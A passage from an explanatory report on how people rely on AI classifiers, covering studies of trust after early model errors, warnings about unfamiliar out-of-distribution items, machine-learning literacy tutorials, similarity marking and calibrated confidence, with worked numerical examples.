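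In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues measured behaviour as well as trust. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images in one session. The model placed 60% of the boxes correctly overall. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The three groups trusted the model almost equally at the end, with averages between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7. Order had a clear effect only on hard images where the model misplaced the box. For these images, the final boxes of people who had seen more errors early overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups.

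The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 images. The model was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate in the first session, depending on the group. Participants then heard that the model had been updated, and everyone saw the same second session, in which it was 60% accurate. Its accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with it in the second or how much they trusted it afterwards, and only slightly changed the accuracy of their corrections.

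In both studies, early errors reduced reliance within a session among people who could recognise the errors, but they reduced the entomologists' trust much more. One likely reason is that the entomologists saw 21 errors in a row, whereas the face model was at least 40% accurate in each half of the session. The measures also differed, since the entomologists rated their trust eight times and the other participants only once, after seeing the whole set. Experts may also judge mistakes in their own field more harshly than people judge a misplaced box.

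The Delft experiment also included both orders. Among people who debugged the errors first, the rate of switching to the AI's answer fell from 39% to 29%. This drop looks to He and colleagues like a sign of a bad first impression, but the groups did not differ significantly. Correcting a model may itself reduce trust in the model, whatever the order. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan in which people who could correct a model trusted it less, with no effect of order across sessions.

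A tutorial followed by real decisions is more like the two-session experiment than the single-session ones, which suggests that order may matter little. However, Pesenti and colleagues think their participants reset their expectations because they believed the model had changed. People who finish a tutorial go on to use the same model, so they don't have that reason to forget its mistakes.

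## Warning people that the model may fail on unfamiliar items

A designer can build lessons from a model's mistakes only after someone has found them. Before a model is used on new material, people may not know which items it will get wrong, but the designer usually knows what data it was trained on. The designer can at least warn people that the model may be less accurate on items unlike that data.

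### What people need in order to use a warning

To benefit from such a warning, a person has to recognise that an item is unlike the training data and have a better answer than the model's.

Suppose a classifier was trained only on reviews of Chicago hotels, and an on-screen notice warns that it may make more mistakes on other kinds of review. The model labels a review of a New York hotel as fake. On reviews like this, it is right 65% of the time (an invented figure). A reader who doesn't know that the training reviews were all about Chicago hotels sees an ordinary hotel review and follows the label, so the warning has no effect. Another reader knows where the training reviews came from and decides without the model. Unaided people in the 2019 experiment were right only 51% of the time, and if this reader is no better, their accuracy on such reviews will be 14 percentage points lower than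 if they had followed the model.

False alarms can also cancel out the benefit. The next table, also with invented figures, gives the overall accuracy in per cent of a skilled and an unskilled person. Both decide alone when they suspect the model and follow it otherwise. One item in five is unfamiliar. The model is right on 85% of familiar items and 55% of unfamiliar ones. Working alone, the skilled person is right on 70% of both kinds and the unskilled person on 51%.

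| When the person decides alone | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| On every unfamiliar item | 82.0 | 78.2 |
| On every unfamiliar item and a fifth of the familiar ones | 79.6 | 72.8 |
| Always | 70.0 | 51.0 |

Even the skilled person gains only 3 points by recognising every unfamiliar item, and loses most of that gain by wrongly suspecting a fifth of the familiar ones. The unskilled person does best by ignoring the warning.

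### Relying more on the model when items are unfamiliar

People don't necessarily become more cautious when items are unfamiliar. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) found that, under covariate shift, people relied on the model more for out-of-distribution items because they thought they were worse at those items themselves.

Continuing to follow the model after a warning can be sensible. If unfamiliar items lower the model's accuracy from 85% to 65% and a person's from 70% to 55%, the person should still follow the model. If the person's accuracy stays at 70%, they should decide alone. People therefore need to compare the change in the model's accuracy with the change in their own, but a warning describes only the model's. According to *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people struggle to judge both their own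 accuracy and the system's, so they can't tell which is better.

In Liu and colleagues' study, by contrast, people agreed with the model less often about the unfamiliar, younger defendants. Difficulty alone can't explain the difference, since unaided people were also less accurate on those defendants. However, Chiang and Yin's explanation is about how difficult people think the items are, which may not match how accurate they are.

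Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get no feedback judge the model by how often it agrees with them on items they feel sure about. If people are surest about familiar items, their opinion of the model will come mostly from the items it handles best.

How much agreement can reveal also depends on how good the person is at the task. With two possible answers, a person and a model agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the person's accuracy is *h*, the model's is *m*, and their errors are independent, then

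agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

| Person's accuracy | Agreement with a model that is 85% accurate | Agreement with a model that is 55% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 54% |
| 55% | 53.5% | 50.5% |

When the model's accuracy drops from 85% to 55%, the more accurate person's agreement with it falls by 24 points. They would need to compare about 60 items of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The other person's agreement falls by only 3 points, so they would need about 4,300 items of each kind. Task knowledge therefore helps people both notice that a model has become unreliable and replace its answers. If people and the model tend to make the same mistakes, agreement is an even worse guide to the model's accuracy.

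Telling people the model's accuracy may not help either if the figure comes from a random split. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that both the accuracy people are told and the accuracy they observe affect their trust. Readers may apply a figure measured on Chicago hotels to a New York review. Separate figures for each city would be more useful, but they would require collecting labelled reviews from those cities.

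### Teaching people about machine learning

The tutorials on hotel reviews taught the patterns in one task. A more general lesson could explain how models learn from data and why they can fail on new material. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, tested such lessons in an experiment that varied whether people had a tutorial, whether it was interactive and how much it covered. The experiment measured reliance on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution items. Both measurements are needed because a tutorial that lowered reliance equally on the two kinds of item would have taught people to distrust the model without teaching them when they should distrust it.

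A literacy tutorial should be most useful to people who are already good at the task, because general knowledge about models does not replace knowledge of the task.

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) found in *Misplaced Trust* that people's misplaced trust in a model persisted even when they knew a lot about machine learning. It also persisted when they saw that the system had low confidence in its prediction, which is much like a warning about a single item. Suresh and colleagues suggest that skill in mathematics and logic may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning.

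All four types of system information they tested increased people's trust in the recommendations. This fits the 2019 hotel-review experiment, where even randomly placed highlights made people follow the label more often. Liu and colleagues also note that in earlier research, people tended to agree with a model more when they had more information about its predictions. A display that combines a warning with highlights and a confidence score could therefore increase reliance, even if the warning alone would have reduced it.

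More recent tutorials also cover language models. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) tested interactive simulations in which 605 people could form hypotheses about an AI system, run experiments and watch how it behaved. The lessons covered fairness, bias in language models, and whether a dataset represents the people it is supposed to describe. The last topic is directly relevant to recognising unfamiliar items, but the study assessed how well people learned the concepts. People can understand why a dataset is unrepresentative without getting better at deciding which of a model's answers to accept.

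### Marking the unfamiliar items

An interface can also show people which items are unfamiliar to the model. *Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets* (2015) describes BrainCel, a prototype in which each spreadsheet row is an item, coloured by the model's confidence. Green rows are well covered by the training data. Red rows are unlike their nearest neighbours in the training set, so they are either outliers or kinds of item that the set doesn't represent well.

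A common way to measure how unlike two items are is to take the difference on each feature, divide it by that feature's standard deviation, and combine the results:

distance = √[((x₁ − t₁) / s₁)² + … + ((xₙ − tₙ) / sₙ)²]

Here *x* is the new item, *t* is a training item and *s* is the standard deviation of each feature. The distance to the nearest training item shows how unfamiliar the new item is.

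A large distance does not always mean a large risk of error. Suppose age has a standard deviation of 10 years, previous arrests have a standard deviation of 3, and the model learned only from defendants aged 25 or over.

| New defendant | Nearest defendant in the training data | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 19, 2 arrests | Aged 25, 2 arrests | 0.6 |
| Aged 45, 15 arrests | Aged 45, 9 arrests | 2.0 |

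The interface would mark the 45-year-old as much less familiar. But if the risk of missing a court date changes sharply between 18 and 25, the model may be badly wrong about the 19-year-old. It may be right about the 45-year-old if the difference between nine and 15 arrests hardly matters.

Similarity to the training data can't reveal every kind of shift either. If writers of fake reviews learned to avoid naming the city, new fakes could closely resemble the genuine reviews in that data. An interface would mark them as familiar even though the old patterns no longer applied.

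In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested the effect of marking items, using online experiments where people could adjust an AI's numerical predictions. They expected people to adjust the predictions for familiar and unfamiliar items by amounts that were too similar, which they call naïve adjusting. Suppose an AI's estimates of delivery times are 2 minutes too short for ordinary orders and 20 minutes too short for unusually large ones. Someone who adds 8 minutes to the ordinary orders and 14 to the large ones would overestimate the ordinary orders by 6 minutes and underestimate the large ones by 6.

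The first experiment compared people who saw a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar items with people who saw only one kind. Those who saw the mixture were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in telling the two kinds apart, since people who saw only one kind didn't have to vary their adjustments from one item to the next.

In the second experiment, a warning told people when an item's feature values lay outside the usual range of the training data, and an "endorsement" told them when the values were familiar. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports these average reductions in people's distance from the best prediction:

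| What people saw | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Endorsements on familiar items | 28% |
| Warnings on unfamiliar items | 35% |
| Both | 49% |

People who saw both warnings and endorsements had about 22% less error than people who saw warnings alone (1 − 0.51 / 0.65). If every unfamiliar item carries a warning, endorsements add no information, because an item without a warning must be familiar. But people may not draw that conclusion from a missing warning, much as readers of toxic comments paid too little attention to passages without highlights.

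The remaining error was probably considerable. If the 49% reduction also applied to the first experiment, people who saw a mixture of items would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind. In a third experiment, the warnings and endorsements also worked when some items were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

These are the most encouraging results for warnings about unfamiliar items, but they may not carry over to text classification. A person can partly correct a numerical estimate, and any change in the right direction reduces the error if it doesn't overshoot. Someone judging hotel reviews has to accept or reject each label, and if they can't recognise fakes, they don't know which labels to reject.

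### Highlights and confidence scores as warnings

Highlights can reveal that an item is unfamiliar, as a highlight on "Chicago" does in a New York review. But a bag-of-words model ignores words that never appeared in its training data. If "Manhattan" was not in the training reviews, it has no weight and so gets no highlight, even though it is one of the clearest signs that the review comes from somewhere else. An interface could mark unknown words separately to show readers how much of a text the model ignored.

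The model's confidence is a poor substitute for a similarity score, because a linear model's confidence rises as its score moves away from zero, whether or not the item is familiar. If "Chicago" has a weight of −0.9, one mention in a New York review adds −0.9 to the score, and four mentions add −3.6. With everything else equal, a guest who repeatedly compares the two cities therefore raises the model's confidence that the review is fake.

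A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the items to which it gives 80% confidence. Scores that are calibrated in-distribution can be far too high out-of-distribution. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that telling people about an AI's calibration had both benefits and drawbacks. One likely difficulty is that people told that the scores are generally too high still don't know how much to discount a particular score.

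### Better judgement or less reliance

A warning can appear to make people better at telling right predictions from wrong ones when it has only made them less willing to follow the model. Suppose people judge 100 familiar items and 100 unfamiliar ones, each with two possible answers, and the model is 85% accurate on the familiar items and 55% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. Before the warning, people agree with 80% of all predictions, whether right or wrong. After it, they agree with only 60% of the predictions on unfamiliar items, again whether right or wrong.

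| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the model is right | 80% | 72% |
| Agreement when the model is wrong | 80% | 65% |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar items | 53% | 51% |
| Accuracy on all items | 62% | 61% |

After the warning, people are less accurate and still can't tell right from wrong predictions among the unfamiliar items. The warning seems to have worked because overreliance falls by 15 points and agreement with correct predictions by only 8. These overall rates fall by different amounts only because a larger share of the model's errors than of its correct predictions were on unfamiliar items. An experiment on warnings therefore has to report accuracy, and also agreement with right and wrong predictions separately for familiar and unfamiliar items.

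The same problem affects warnings about language models. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft report on early research, cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises product teams to test them with users. A general notice that an assistant can make mistakes is the same for every answer, so it doesn't show which answers are wrong. It can improve people's judgement only if it prompts them to check an answer against something else, such as a source or their own knowledge. Unfamiliar questions are also harder to recognise with a language model than with a hotel-review classifier, because few users know what the language model was trained on.
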